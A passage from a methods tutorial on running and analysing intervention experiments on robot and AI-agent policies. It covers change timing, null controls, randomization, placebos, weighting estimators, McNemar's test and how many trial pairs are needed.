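The difference between the early-change and unchanged runs is the effect of working in the changed world. The difference between the late-change and early-change runs is the effect of timing, which combines the progress the robot has made with the shorter time it has left. The difference between the late-change and unchanged runs is the total effect.

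In the camera-shift test, for example, X-VLA succeeded in 82.8% of unchanged runs, 49.4% of early-change runs and 63.8% of late-change runs. The early change lowered the success rate by about 33 points, while the late change, which came midway through the run, lowered it by 19, about 14 points less.

Some changes can't be made in exactly the same way early and late in a run. For example, a block can't slip from the gripper before the robot has picked it up, so the early-change run starts with the block lying where it would have landed. The two runs then differ in more than the timing of the change.

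### Why a late change can do less harm

Across the ten policies in CALVIN-MAX, average success on the affected instruction was 69.9% with no change, 60.5% with an early change and 63.0% with a late one. Timing had a detectable effect only for perceptual changes, such as camera shifts, sensor noise and new lighting, which alter what the policy observes. In cases where the change took place, success was 5.4 points higher with a late perceptual change than with an early one (95% interval 4.3 to 6.4). For physical changes, such as a moved block, an obstacle or a push on the arm, the difference was −0.6 points (−2.2 to 0.9).

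In one pair of runs, the robot had to switch off a light. When the image became corrupted late, the robot's hand was already at the switch, and it finished within 15 steps. When the image was corrupted from the start, the light was still on after 100 steps. Progress toward a block is less useful if the block then moves. Even so, in most failures after the target moved, the robot did not reach for the old position. Its hand passed through that position in only 27 of 150 failures.

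To test whether earlier progress explains the benefit, Pakdamansavoji added a run that returned the arm and the policy's memory to their state at the start of the instruction but left the perceptual change in place. Rewinding lowered every policy's success by 3.0 to 20.4 points compared with the late-change run. If progress were the whole explanation, the rewound run should have matched the early-change run, but it matched within the planned margin of 3 points for only three of the ten policies.

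Much of the remaining gap arose because the two runs had different numbers of steps available. The rewound robot had only the steps left when the change arrived, typically 28 to 66 fewer than in the early-change run. When Pakdamansavoji gave both runs the same step limit, the largest gap shrank from 12.4 points to 1.3. This check came after the results were known, so it supports the explanation but doesn't confirm it for the other policies.

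The commands still waiting in a chunk when the image changes can also help. X-VLA carries out 20 commands before it receives another image. The late-change run beat the rewound run by 6.2 points, and discarding the remaining commands when the image changed removed 4.7 of those points. The old commands came from a clear image and were apparently better than new ones from a corrupted image.

Changes that stay in place also affect later instructions. Among cases where all three runs completed the affected instruction, success on the next one was 85.5% with no change, 78.0% after an early change and 77.5% after a late one. The change still made the task harder, but its timing no longer mattered much. All these results come from one simulator.

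### Running the procedure without a change

In a null control, the investigator follows the whole procedure for making a change but changes nothing. Any difference in outcome then comes from imperfect matching or chance, and a real effect has to be distinguishable from such differences. For example, HiMem-WAM's success rate was almost the same whether or not the camera moved midway, but 66 cases went from success to failure and 67 went from failure to success. Null controls would be needed to show how many of those 133 outcomes would have changed even if the camera hadn't moved.

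Pakdamansavoji required each policy to pass such a check before testing. Of 293 null runs, 283 reproduced the unchanged run bit for bit, and 290 gave the same result on every instruction. The other ten diverged because the software recalculates which objects are touching after any change, and it did this in the null runs too. When Pakdamansavoji repeated those runs without that step, all ten matched exactly.

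The procedure for making a change had therefore disturbed the simulation slightly even when no change was made. A null control can detect such a disturbance only if it includes every step of the real procedure. On a physical robot, if someone handles the gripper to attach pads before one trial, they should handle it the same way before a trial without pads.

A null control cannot catch an error that arises only when the investigator moves something. CALVIN judges success by comparing the scene with a record from the start of the instruction, so a block moved by the investigator can look like one pushed by the robot. In an early version of the study, the software failed to update this record for some moved objects. A push on the arm while it carried a block seemed to lower one policy's success by 63 points, but the drop was only 1 point after the error was corrected. Investigators can find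 such errors by making the change while keeping the robot still and checking whether the verdict changes.

### When the change never happens

An investigator may plan to move the bowl when the hand comes within 6 cm of the cube, but in some runs the hand never gets that close. Coverage is the share of assigned trials in which the intervention took place. In LIBERO-MAX, it ranged from about 88% to 97% across policies. In CALVIN-MAX, 73.6% of perceptual changes and 52.1% of physical ones took place.

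In about a fifth of the CALVIN-MAX cases, for both physical and perceptual changes, the robot had already failed an earlier instruction. In another 6% to 8%, it never reached the point where the change was due. The main difference was that 20.3% of physical changes were impossible or failed a validity check, compared with 0.5% of perceptual ones. For instance, there might be no suitable place to put an obstacle.

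Discarding these trials can create an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose an engineer makes 100 runs in which the bowl should move and 100 in which it should stay put. In each set, the hand fails to reach the cube 20 times, and 60 of the other 80 runs succeed. Both sets have a success rate of 60%, so moving the bowl has made no difference. If the engineer discards the 20 runs in which the bowl should have moved but didn't, the success rate in that set rises to 60 out of 80, or 75%, and moving the bowl seems to help.

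Discarding both runs of each affected pair avoids this error, but the result describes only the cases that a policy reached. For the eight main changes in CALVIN-MAX, coverage was 80.5% for FLOWER and 44.6% for 3D Diffuser Actor. A comparison based only on completed changes would test these policies on different sets of cases, and the weaker policy's set would leave out many chains on which it had failed early.

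Both benchmarks therefore keep every assigned case in their main success rates. In CALVIN-MAX, a pair in which the change never took place counts as having no difference, so for a single policy

effect over all assigned cases = coverage × effect where the change took place

A push on the arm, for example, took place in 74% of cases and lowered success by 5.6 points in those cases. The product, about 4.1 points, is close to the reported average drop of 4.2 over all assigned cases (the formula is exact only for each policy separately). A small overall effect can mean that a change did little harm or that it rarely happened, and readers need the coverage figure to tell which.

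Pakdamansavoji compared the timing of perceptual and physical changes only in cases where the change took place, because including all assigned cases would have mixed the effect of each kind of change with how often it took place. However, the validity checks removed far more physical cases than perceptual ones, so the remaining physical changes may not be typical of those the study set out to test.

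## Assigning interventions at random

Matching accounts only for differences the investigator knows about and can control. Other differences can still distort a comparison, especially if they also affect which runs receive the intervention.

Suppose that operators watch 200 runs and can step in to help the robot. Half of the runs have a hard start, with the cube against a wall, and half have an easy one. The operators help in 80 of the hard runs and 20 of the easy ones, with these results:

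| | Success with help | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard start** | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| **Easy start** | 18 of 20 (90%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| **All runs** | 50 of 100 (50%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

Help raises the success rate by 20 points after a hard start and by 5 after an easy one. Over all runs, though, the success rate is 22 points lower in runs with help than in runs without it, because the operators mostly helped in runs that were likely to fail anyway. Difficulty is a confounder because it affects both which runs get help and whether they succeed.

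The raw difference combines two quantities:

raw difference = benefit of help in the helped runs + difference the two groups would have shown if nobody had helped

The benefit is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points. Without help, the helped runs would have succeeded 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 85% = 33% of the time, which is 39 points below the other group's 72%. The sum is 17 − 39 = −22 points.

If a coin toss decides which runs get help, about half of the runs in each group have a hard start. The expected success rate is then 65% with help (the average of 40% and 90%) and 52.5% without it. The difference of 12.5 points is the average of the two real benefits, 20 and 5 points.

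An investigator who had logged the difficulty of each start could also avoid the error by comparing hard starts only with other hard starts. But operators may react to things that no log contains, such as a strange noise from the gripper. *An Introduction to Causal Inference Methods for Observational Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Lee, Ajaykumar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot with an optional feature that makes it follow its owner around. People who choose the feature may trust robots more, and so may use the robot more even without the feature. Surveys measure trust only roughly, so adjusting for their results would remove only part of the confounding. Assigning the intervention by coin toss avoids this confounding because the toss does not depend on trust, gripper noise or anything else about the run.

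### Help in real logs

Operators tend to intervene when a robot is in trouble. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people with experience steering robots supervised three simulated tasks and took over when they saw fit. The robot made less progress just before a takeover than at other times. But the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, by the study's own measure of action quality.

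In *Body and Soul* (2026), a vision-language model supervised a robot policy and could reword the policy's instruction or take over the arm. The experiment had 200 pairs of runs, each with one supervised and one unsupervised run. Only the supervised run succeeded in 37 pairs, and only the unsupervised run in 11. Because each pair covers both conditions, these counts are evidence about the supervisor as a whole. As the researchers caution, they do not show what a takeover contributes, because the model generally took over after the policy had stalled or made a mistake.

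The model reworded the instruction or took over from the policy in 27 of the 37 gains. In 23 of those, the researchers found that the policy stalled at some stage, the model intervened, and the robot then completed that stage. This suggests that the interventions helped, but the policy might have got past the stall by trying again. It did so in one of the other four runs, after both a new instruction and an attempted regrasp had failed.

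The same problem can affect what a robot learns from logs. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained an exploring robot to request help, using 134 simulated runs in which operators could step in when the robot stopped making progress. They scored an intervention's helpfulness by how much new area the robot explored afterwards. If the robot was about to free itself anyway, the help would look useful even if it made no difference. They also scored the robot's own ability on the stretches it drove without guidance, which were probably easier than average.

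### Randomizing the order within a pair

Pairing balances hard and easy starts between the two conditions, because each start is run once with the intervention and once without it. But object placement, lighting or hardware wear still differs slightly between physical runs, and *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, reports that such differences can change a task's difficulty considerably.

Some of these differences depend on which run comes first. For example, the gripper's motor may cool while an engineer lays out a new start and then warm up during the first run of the pair. If a warm motor lowers success by 10 points and the padded fingers always go second, the pads will look 10 points worse than they are. Tossing a coin for the order of each pair gives each type of finger the warm motor about half the time.

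The hardware tests in *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) follow this pattern with several versions of a policy. At each fixed start, the robot runs every version in a random order before moving on to the next start, and the operator doesn't know which version is running. This also evens out lapses in the operator's attention across the versions.

For a comparison of two conditions, the procedure could be:

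1. Choose the starting layouts and write down the rule for success.
2. For each layout, plan an even number of pairs. Put the intervention first in half of them and second in the other half, and shuffle which pairs get which order.
3. Shuffle the order of the layouts too, and save the complete list before the first trial.
4. Have the operator set the scene before learning which condition comes next. Otherwise, someone who hopes the pads will work may place the cube a little more favorably for them.
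5. Run both trials of a pair in one session, and analyze each under its assigned condition, even if the intervention never took place (the coverage problem described earlier).

Each layout is a block, a group of similar trials in which both conditions occur equally often. Blocking keeps chance from giving one condition most of the hard starts. If 10 of 20 starts are hard and an investigator assigns help to 10 of the 20 at random without blocking, one condition gets at least 7 of the hard starts in about 18% of draws. Randomly assigning help to 5 of the 10 hard starts and 5 of the 10 easy ones prevents this.

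Random assignment also works when the investigator can't restore the starting state. A robot that clears restaurant tables never clears the same arrangement of dishes twice, so its trials can't be paired. The investigator can still classify each table as hard or easy by a fixed rule, then toss a coin to decide whether to apply the intervention. This estimates the average effect over many tables, and it usually takes more trials than a paired comparison because the tables vary so much.

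Random order does not remove carry-over, the effect of one trial on the next. Suppose the real success rates are 50% with bare fingers and 70% with pads, but the pads leave the cube slightly sticky, so bare fingers succeed 60% of the time when they go second. With random order, bare fingers average 55%, and the pads seem to add 15 points instead of 20. The engineer could clean the cube between trials, or compare only the first trials of the pairs if every pair starts with a clean cube. If carry-over is substantial, Lee and colleagues recommend treating the conditions as a sequence and counting what came earlier as part of the treatment.

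### An inert intervention for comparison

Even a randomized comparison may not show which part of an intervention worked. Suppose a program interrupts the robot before it swings the cube toward the bowl, then makes the gripper squeeze harder. The interruption also pauses the arm, which lets the cube stop swinging and gives the policy a new image. If more cubes reach the bowl, the pause may be the reason, rather than the tighter grip.

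The solution is a placebo, an intervention that resembles the real one but lacks the part being tested. Here it would be a pause of the same length with no extra squeeze.

In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built this comparison into a test design for software agents that carry out security tasks. They run the same task three times from each starting seed. The baseline run gets no message, the rescue run gets a message with information meant to remove one suspected obstacle, and the placebo run gets a message with the same number of bytes and lines but no useful guidance. They mainly compare the rescue and placebo runs, which separates the effect of the information from the effect of being interrupted by a message.

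They fix the messages, the order of the runs and the trigger in advance. The trigger can be a certain turn or event, but it can't depend on whether the run is going well, since that would bring back the operators' habit of helping runs in trouble. They record whether each run reached the trigger and whether the message arrived. The main outcome is the next checkpoint that the message should affect, because final success also depends on everything that happens later. For the extra squeeze, that would be whether the cube is still in the hand at the end of the swing.

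The baseline run is necessary because a placebo may do harm. For example, an irrelevant sentence added to the instruction might confuse a VLA policy. If success were 50% in baseline runs, 35% with the placebo and 50% with the rescue message, the information would appear to raise success by 15 percentage points relative to the placebo, but sending the message would not improve on the baseline.

### A coin toss at each decision

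Assigning whole runs at random shows whether an intervention helps, but not when it helps. To learn when, an investigator can randomize repeatedly within a run. Medical researchers use this design in studies of phone apps. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) describes HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk. At five times each day, the system randomizes whether to send a suggestion to be active, with a 40% chance of sending one. Over 42 days, that makes 210 random assignments per person, and the researchers can count the person's steps in the hour after each one.

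Some moments are unsuitable for randomization. In *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021) explain that a suggestion could be dangerous while someone is driving, so the system never sends one then. The trial therefore can't show how suggestions would affect people while they are driving.

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, apply this design to AI agents that work through software tools. They define in advance which points in a run are eligible, such as every moment when the agent proposes to use a tool. At each one, the system records the proposal and the history so far, then assigns the intervention or no intervention. If Aₜ is 1 for the intervention and 0 otherwise, and hₜ is the history before the assignment, then

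P(Aₜ = 1 | hₜ) = 1/2

The run continues, with a new toss at the next eligible point. In two of their three experiments, the intervention is to have a stronger model review the proposed action.

With random assignment, the investigator can compare many moments when the agent's action was reviewed with many similar moments when it was not, without having to save a state and return to it.

### Weighting the results

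The probabilities don't have to be 1/2, as long as the investigator knows them. Suppose that in the opening example, a random number generator had chosen which runs got help, with a probability of 0.8 after a hard start and 0.2 after an easy one. The raw success rates would be just as misleading, but dividing each success by the probability of that run's assignment corrects them:

with help: (32 / 0.8 + 18 / 0.2) / 200 = (40 + 90) / 200 = 65%

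without help: (4 / 0.2 + 68 / 0.8) / 200 = (20 + 85) / 200 = 52.5%

These are the rates that the coin toss would give on average. Each helped run with an easy start counts five times because only one easy start in five got help. When human operators choose which runs to help, nobody knows the probability that a run gets help, and it may depend on things nobody recorded.

The same method works for several decisions. Suppose the robot can give the cube an extra squeeze just before lifting it and again just before the swing. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the options that the run actually received, a₁ and a₂, and let y be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The probability of a run is

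P(h₁) × p₁ × P(h₂ | h₁, a₁) × p₂ × P(y | h₂, a₂)

Dividing by p₁ × p₂ leaves

P(h₁) × P(h₂ | h₁, a₁) × P(y | h₂, a₂)

which is the run's probability if every run received a₁ and then a₂. The success rate of that plan can therefore be estimated from n runs as

(1/n) × sum of y / (p₁ × p₂) over the runs that followed the plan

Suppose a coin decides each squeeze in 400 runs, and exactly 100 runs get each combination:

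| | No squeeze before the swing | Squeeze before the swing |
|---|---|---|
| **No squeeze before the lift** | 40 successes | 70 successes |
| **Squeeze before the lift** | 70 successes | 80 successes |

Each combination has a probability of 1/4, so each success counts four times. The estimated success rate is 4 × 70 / 400 = 70% with a squeeze only before the lift, and 4 × 40 / 400 = 40% with no squeeze.

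The investigator may instead want the effect of the squeeze before the lift while the later squeeze stays random. Then only the first assignment needs a weight. Each success counts as +2 with the first squeeze and −2 without it. With 150 successes with that squeeze and 110 without it in 400 trials, the estimate is (2 × 150 − 2 × 110) / 400 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

This estimate is right on average but can vary a great deal by chance. Sawarni and colleagues reduce the variation by predicting each outcome from the history. Let m₁ and m₀ be the predicted success rates with and without the intervention, and p the probability of the intervention. Each decision then contributes

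m₁ − m₀ + (y − m₁) / p if the intervention took place

m₁ − m₀ − (y − m₀) / (1 − p) if it did not

Only the difference between the outcome and the prediction gets a weight. With predictions of 0.75 and 0.55 for the squeeze before the lift, the contributions range from −1.3 to 1.3 instead of −2 to 2, but they still average 0.20. Because the assignment probabilities are known, poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The predictions for each run come from a model fitted to other runs.

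### Effects that depend on later interventions

The 20-point effect of the squeeze before the lift depends on how often another squeeze follows. The first squeeze adds 30 points if none follows and 10 if one always does. This difference comes from carry-over within the run, because a cube that the fingers already hold firmly gains less from another squeeze. The separate effects also can't be added up, because each squeeze adds 30 points when it is the only one, but both together add 40.

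A report on such a trial therefore has to state what happens after the decision in question. Sawarni and colleagues estimate an intervention's effect when later interventions are still assigned at random, and its effect when no others follow. They also estimate the gain from following a complete rule, such as reviewing every order cancellation, over never intervening.

Every option that the investigator wants to evaluate needs a nonzero probability at every relevant history. If the system always squeezes again when the cube has tilted, no run shows what happens to a tilted cube without that squeeze, and the formula would divide by zero. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because if an option is chosen with probability 0.01, one lucky run with that option counts a hundred times.

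Long runs cause the same difficulty even with fair coins. With ten decision points, only one run in 1,024 goes without any intervention. Sawarni and colleagues estimate the effects of intervening once or following a rule by using a statistical model of how each intervention's effect depends on the history. If the model is wrong, the estimates can be wrong too. They checked the model for one agent in a simulated customer-service task. They used it with 2,280 randomized runs to estimate the gains from nine review rules, then tested each rule directly in 456 new runs. Both methods gave positive estimates for all nine rules, and the direct estimate fell within the model's 95% interval for eight of them.

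Carry-over also limits how the investigator can group the results. It is safe to group decisions by what happened before the toss, but grouping them by what happened afterwards can mislead. For example, the investigator might judge the squeeze before the lift only in runs where the cube was still in the hand at the swing. If that squeeze saves some poor grasps, those grasps are counted, while similar grasps without the squeeze have already failed and are left out, so the squeeze could appear useless or harmful.

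All decisions in a run share its final outcome, so 300 runs with ten decisions each are not 3,000 independent results. Sawarni and colleagues therefore treat the run as the unit when they calculate uncertainty.

Their experiments show why the moment of intervention matters. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing an agent's proposed actions on time and calculation tasks raised its score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8), which could be due to chance. Within that group, reviewing only the calls that built a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). With so many groups, some intervals will exclude zero by chance, so the researchers recommend retesting the most promising groups in a separate trial.

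All of these experiments used software agents, and apparently no published robot study randomizes help at successive points within a run. The design would suit a robot whose policy issues action chunks, because the end of each chunk is a natural decision point. But robot runs take longer, and withholding help may be unsafe, such as when the arm is about to hit someone. As with the drivers, the investigator would have to exclude those moments from the randomization and from the conclusions.

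### Redrawing one recorded decision

Sequential randomization gives averages over many runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method for a single failed run of a software agent. For each decision in the run, the method returns to the state before that decision, lets the same policy decide again, and continues the run to the end. Repeating this many times shows how often the run would still have failed from that point.

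Rerunning a decision from an earlier state works only if the policy is partly random, because otherwise the policy would make the same decision every time. It also requires restoring that state, which is impossible with physical robots and can be inexact even in software.

Redrawing one decision also redraws all the later ones. Suppose a robot chooses an approach direction, chooses how tightly to grip a cube, and then lifts it. It grips too loosely half the time, the cube always falls after a loose grip, and nothing else affects the outcome. If the investigator redraws either the approach direction or the grip in a failed run, the robot chooses its grip again, so half of the new runs succeed. If the investigator redraws only the lift, every new run fails because the grip is already loose.

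Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest decision where redrawing has an effect that chance is unlikely to explain. In this example, that decision is the grip. The rule finds the last point at which a new decision could save the run, but the original mistake may have come earlier. If the robot sometimes catches a slipping cube by slowing down, the rule could select the swing speed even though the loose grip caused the slip. With few repetitions, it could also miss a small effect late in the run and select an earlier decision.

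When a failure requires two bad decisions, their separate effects add up to more than their combined effect. Shah tested an artificial model of this kind, in which the two decisions together accounted for 91 percentage points of the failure rate. Using the Shapley value to divide the blame assigned them 44 and 45 points, close to the correct equal split. The published validation uses only artificial models, so it doesn't show how well the method works on real agents or robots.

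### Hiding random parts of the image

Random assignment can also show which parts of a camera image affect a robot's commands. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, tested this on π0.5 with a measure called the Interventional Significance Score. The method divides the images into patches and replaces a random selection of them with blurred versions. The policy then calculates its command again. If a* is the original command and aₖ is the command with the k-th selection of blurred patches, the change is

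δₖ = ‖aₖ − a*‖²

A patch's score is the average of δₖ over the selections in which it was blurred. The researchers used 100 selections per moment. With three camera views of 16 × 16 patches, blurring each patch separately would take 768 calculations and could miss patches that matter only in combination.

The score is useful for ranking patches, but an irrelevant patch does not score zero. Suppose an image has two patches, a cube and a wall, and we flip a coin for each to decide whether to blur it. Blurring the cube changes the command by 10 units, and blurring the wall changes nothing. The cube scores 10, but the wall scores 5 because the cube is also blurred in half the cases where the wall is blurred. Subtracting the average change when the patch stays clear, as in the earlier comparison of helped and unhelped runs, would give 10 for the cube and 0 for the wall.

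Zhang, Xu and colleagues also calculated the share of the highest-scoring patches that showed things irrelevant to the task, such as the background. Over 41 simulated tasks, policies succeeded less often on tasks where this share was larger (a correlation of −0.77, the strongest from the five cutoffs they tried). This does not show that attention to the background caused the failures, because nobody assigned the tasks at random. An unfamiliar task could both draw the policy's attention to the background and be harder to do.

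The score can also mislead when several commands would work equally well. If the robot can go around a bottle on either side, blurring an unimportant patch might switch it from left to right, which counts as a large change. Calculating the score took about 5 seconds per moment, compared with 0.08 seconds for a normal command, so the method suits recorded runs better than live ones.

These tests were open loop, so the score measures effects on commands, not on execution or outcome. A shadow might change a command by a few millimeters without affecting the grasp. To find out whether the shadow makes the robot drop cubes, the investigator would have to remove the shadow in randomly chosen runs and let the robot finish the task.

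## Counting paired outcomes and choosing the number of trials

Suppose an engineer has run 64 pairs of trials. Each pair starts from one layout, and the robot attempts the task once with bare fingers and once with rubber pads, in random order. It gets the cube into the bowl in 23 runs with bare fingers and 32 with pads. Whether chance could explain that gain depends on how the results fall within the pairs, which can end in four ways:

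| | Pads: success | Pads: failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare fingers: success** | 20 pairs | 3 pairs (broken) |
| **Bare fingers: failure** | 12 pairs (fixed) | 29 pairs |

A pair is "fixed" if only the run with the intervention succeeds, and "broken" if only the run without it does. Abbas and Seraj (2026), in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, use similar labels for tests of edits to a robot policy's network. The 49 pairs in which both runs ended the same way add equally to both totals, so they cancel out of the difference:

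difference = (fixed − broken) / pairs = (12 − 3) / 64 = 14 percentage points

Only the other 15, the discordant pairs, carry information about whether the pads helped or hurt.

### McNemar's exact test

If the pads make no difference, a discordant pair is as likely to be fixed as broken, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates how often fair coins would split at least as unevenly as the observed pairs. With f fixed pairs, b broken pairs and m the smaller of the two,

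p = 2 × [C(f+b, 0) + C(f+b, 1) + … + C(f+b, m)] / 2^(f+b)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The factor of 2 covers splits in either direction. For 12 fixed and 3 broken,

p = 2 × (1 + 15 + 105 + 455) / 32,768 = 0.035

If the pads did nothing, a split this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, which is below the usual threshold of 5%.

Suppose the engineer had instead found 24 fixed pairs and 15 broken ones. The difference is still 9 pairs in 64, or 14 percentage points, but p is about 0.20. It is higher because a lead of 9 is more likely to arise by chance in 39 coin tosses than in 15.

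The pairs that agree affect the size of the difference but not p. With 12 fixed and 3 broken among 640 pairs, p would still be 0.035, but the difference would be only 1.4 points. The test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach the threshold. Five that all go the same way give p = 2/32 = 0.063, and six give p = 2/64 = 0.031.

Some researchers replace the exact sum with an approximation when there are many discordant pairs. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares policies in paired trials on physical robots, does so when there are 25 or more. The approximation also gives 0.20 for 24 fixed and 15 broken. However, it is unreliable when there are few discordant pairs, and a computer can calculate the exact sum whether there are few or many.

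### An interval for the difference

A p-value does not indicate how large the effect might be. An approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(f − b)/n ± 1.96 × √(f + b − (f − b)²/n) / n

where n is the number of pairs. For 12 fixed and 3 broken, the interval runs from 3 to 25 points. For 24 fixed and 15 broken, it runs from −5 to 33.

Abbas and Seraj calculate their intervals by resampling. They draw n pairs at random from the n observed, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference. After 20,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Both methods can fail with few discordant pairs. In one comparison of 16 pairs, four were broken and none fixed, and the resampled interval ran from −50 to −6 points. It excluded zero because resampling can't produce a fixed pair if the data contain none, whereas the exact test gave p = 0.12.

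A report should therefore include the fixed and broken counts as well as the difference and its interval. *NeutronGym* (2026), which compares AI agents that design scientific instruments, reports the counts so that readers can see how few runs a difference may depend on. In the LIBERO-MAX test of mid-task changes, Zhang and colleagues found that the policy MolmoAct2 lost 1,336 of its successes and gained 264 new ones, a net drop of 13.4 points. Gains and losses can cancel almost completely, as with the 66 losses and 67 gains in the camera test described earlier. The counts also matter for deciding whether to use an intervention. An engineer might reject pads that fix 24 cases and break 15 if those 15 had been reliable until then.

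### The noise floor

Some discordant pairs would occur without any intervention. The noise floor is the share of paired outcomes that differ when nothing has changed. Abbas and Seraj measured it for the VLA policy π0.5 in simulation, using the same random seeds for both runs of each pair:

| Comparison | Pairs | Outcomes that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged policy, putting butter on a box | 16 | 6 (38%) |
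| One edited policy run twice, stacking blocks | 64 | 18 (28%) |
| Change to a single weight with almost no effect, four tasks | 192 | 70 (36%) |
| Unchanged policy, stacking blocks, three reruns | 64 each | 29 to 37 (45% to 58%) |

On the butter task, the unchanged policy succeeded in 14 of 16 runs and then in 8 of 16. All six pairs with different outcomes went from success to failure, which gives p = 0.031. If an engineer had fitted a new gripper between the two sets of runs, it would have appeared to cause a statistically significant drop in success.

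One of the stacking reruns resembles the engineer's experiment even more closely. Although nobody had changed anything, success rose from 26 to 35 of 64, again a gain of 14 points, with 21 pairs "fixed" and 12 "broken".

The cause of this noise is unclear. Some paired runs had different first camera images despite equal seeds, and Abbas and Seraj suspect small variations in how graphics processors calculate the simulation. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, traced the noise in their own runs to the random numbers that the policy uses to choose its actions. They also used π0.5, in a different simulator, and ran each starting scene three times. The three runs disagreed for 39% to 60% of scenes, depending on the task. When the researchers also fixed those numbers, all three runs agreed in each of 100 scenes. They left the numbers free in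 the main tests because a robot in use would also act partly at random.

At the other extreme, nearly all of Pakdamansavoji's null runs kept the same outcomes. Investigators therefore have to measure the noise floor on their own setup. They don't need to subtract it from the result, because McNemar's test already allows for random flips that are equally likely in both directions. But when the noise floor is high, they need more pairs, and they can't assume that the intervention turned any particular failure into a success.

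### How many pairs

To calculate the smallest difference an experiment can reliably detect, let q be the share of discordant pairs. Each pair contributes +1 if fixed, −1 if broken and 0 otherwise. When the true difference is small, the variance of one contribution is close to q, so the standard error of the average over n pairs is about √(q/n).

A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

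smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(q/n)

With q = 0.3, close to what Abbas and Seraj measured in several of their comparisons, the formula gives:

| Pairs | Runs | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 27 points |
| 64 | 128 | 19 points |
| 128 | 256 | 14 points |
| 256 | 512 | 10 points |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many pairs. If the pads really add 14 points, an experiment with 64 pairs has only about an even chance of a significant result.

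To plan an experiment, the investigator can estimate q from null controls, decide on the smallest difference that would matter, and rearrange the formula:

n = 7.84 × q / difference²

With q = 0.3, detecting a gain of 15 points takes 105 pairs, and detecting a gain of 5 points takes 941. The formula is approximate and can give impossible answers when discordant pairs are rare. With 32 pairs and q = 0.1, it gives a detectable difference of 16 points, but the difference can't exceed 10 points if only 10% of pairs are discordant.

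A result that isn't significant is weak evidence that an intervention does nothing, especially with few pairs. Sheng and colleagues called two interventions equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference between them lay within 5 points of zero. They chose this margin in advance. When an interval included zero but extended beyond the margin, they reported only that they had detected no difference.

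### When pairing gains little

Pairing improves precision only if the two runs of a pair tend to succeed or fail together. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the general rule. If Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes with and without the intervention, then

variance with pairs = variance with independent trials − (2/n) × covariance of Y₁ and Y₀

In Sharma's simulated economy, the paired outcomes were strongly correlated, and pairing narrowed the interval for one effect on income to about a tenth of its unpaired width. Pairing doesn't change precision when the correlation is zero, and it makes the estimate less precise when the correlation is negative. The correlation could be negative if one gripper handled only cubes on the left and the other handled only cubes on the right, so that one succeeded wherever the other failed.

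For runs that can only succeed or fail, the share of discordant pairs indicates how much pairing helped. If success rates are p₁ and p₀ and the two runs are unrelated, they disagree with probability

p₁ × (1 − p₀) + p₀ × (1 − p₁)

If both success rates are 50%, unrelated runs disagree in half of pairs, so q is 0.5. If matching the runs lowers q to 0.3, 64 pairs are about as informative as 107 unmatched runs per condition. But in the three stacking reruns, giving both runs the same seed apparently did not reduce disagreement. The paired runs disagreed in 45% to 58% of pairs, compared with the 47% to 51% expected from unrelated runs with the same success rates.

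Pairing is still worthwhile in such a case if it takes little extra effort, because it gives both conditions the same mix of hard and easy starts.

### What counts as one trial

The calculations above assume that each pair's result is independent of the others. Frames of a video are not independent, because a cube that is slipping in one frame is probably slipping in the next. A ten-second run at 20 frames per second has 200 frames but only one final outcome.

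Repeated runs from one starting layout are a less obvious case. Suppose the engineer's 64 pairs came from 8 layouts, each run with 8 different random seeds. If all 12 fixed pairs came from a single layout, the pads may help only when the cube stands in that spot. The usual correction for such groups depends on r, the correlation between the results of two pairs from the same layout:

effective number of pairs = total pairs / (1 + (pairs per layout − 1) × r)

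With r = 0.5, the 64 pairs give about as much information as 14 independent pairs. With r = 1, they give as much as 8, one for each layout. Joy's repeated faults were an example of r = 1, since they gave exactly the same placement error five times.

The unit to count depends on the claim. If the engineer cares about only one layout, each repeat from that layout can count as a separate trial. For a claim about layouts in general, the unit is the layout. For a claim about a training method, the unit is a separately trained policy, because any one policy may have turned out unusually well.

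For each task, Sheng and colleagues ran 324 starting scenes three times each, which gave 972 pairs. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole scenes, keeping each scene's three repeats together. They also report McNemar p-values, but treat them as secondary because the test assumes the repeats are independent and so may overstate the evidence.

All the trials in a session can share a source of error. On one task, the researchers repeated the same 324 pairs in eleven rounds with identical code, and the success rate without the intervention varied by 14.5 points, compared with about 9 expected from independent trials. They found no trend over time and did not identify a cause. Comparing this week's runs with last week's success rate is therefore risky, even in simulation.

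### Testing several suspected causes

An engineer who doesn't know why the robot drops cubes may test the pads, a slower swing, a new camera position and several other changes. If seven changes all do nothing and each independently has a 5% chance of appearing to work, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

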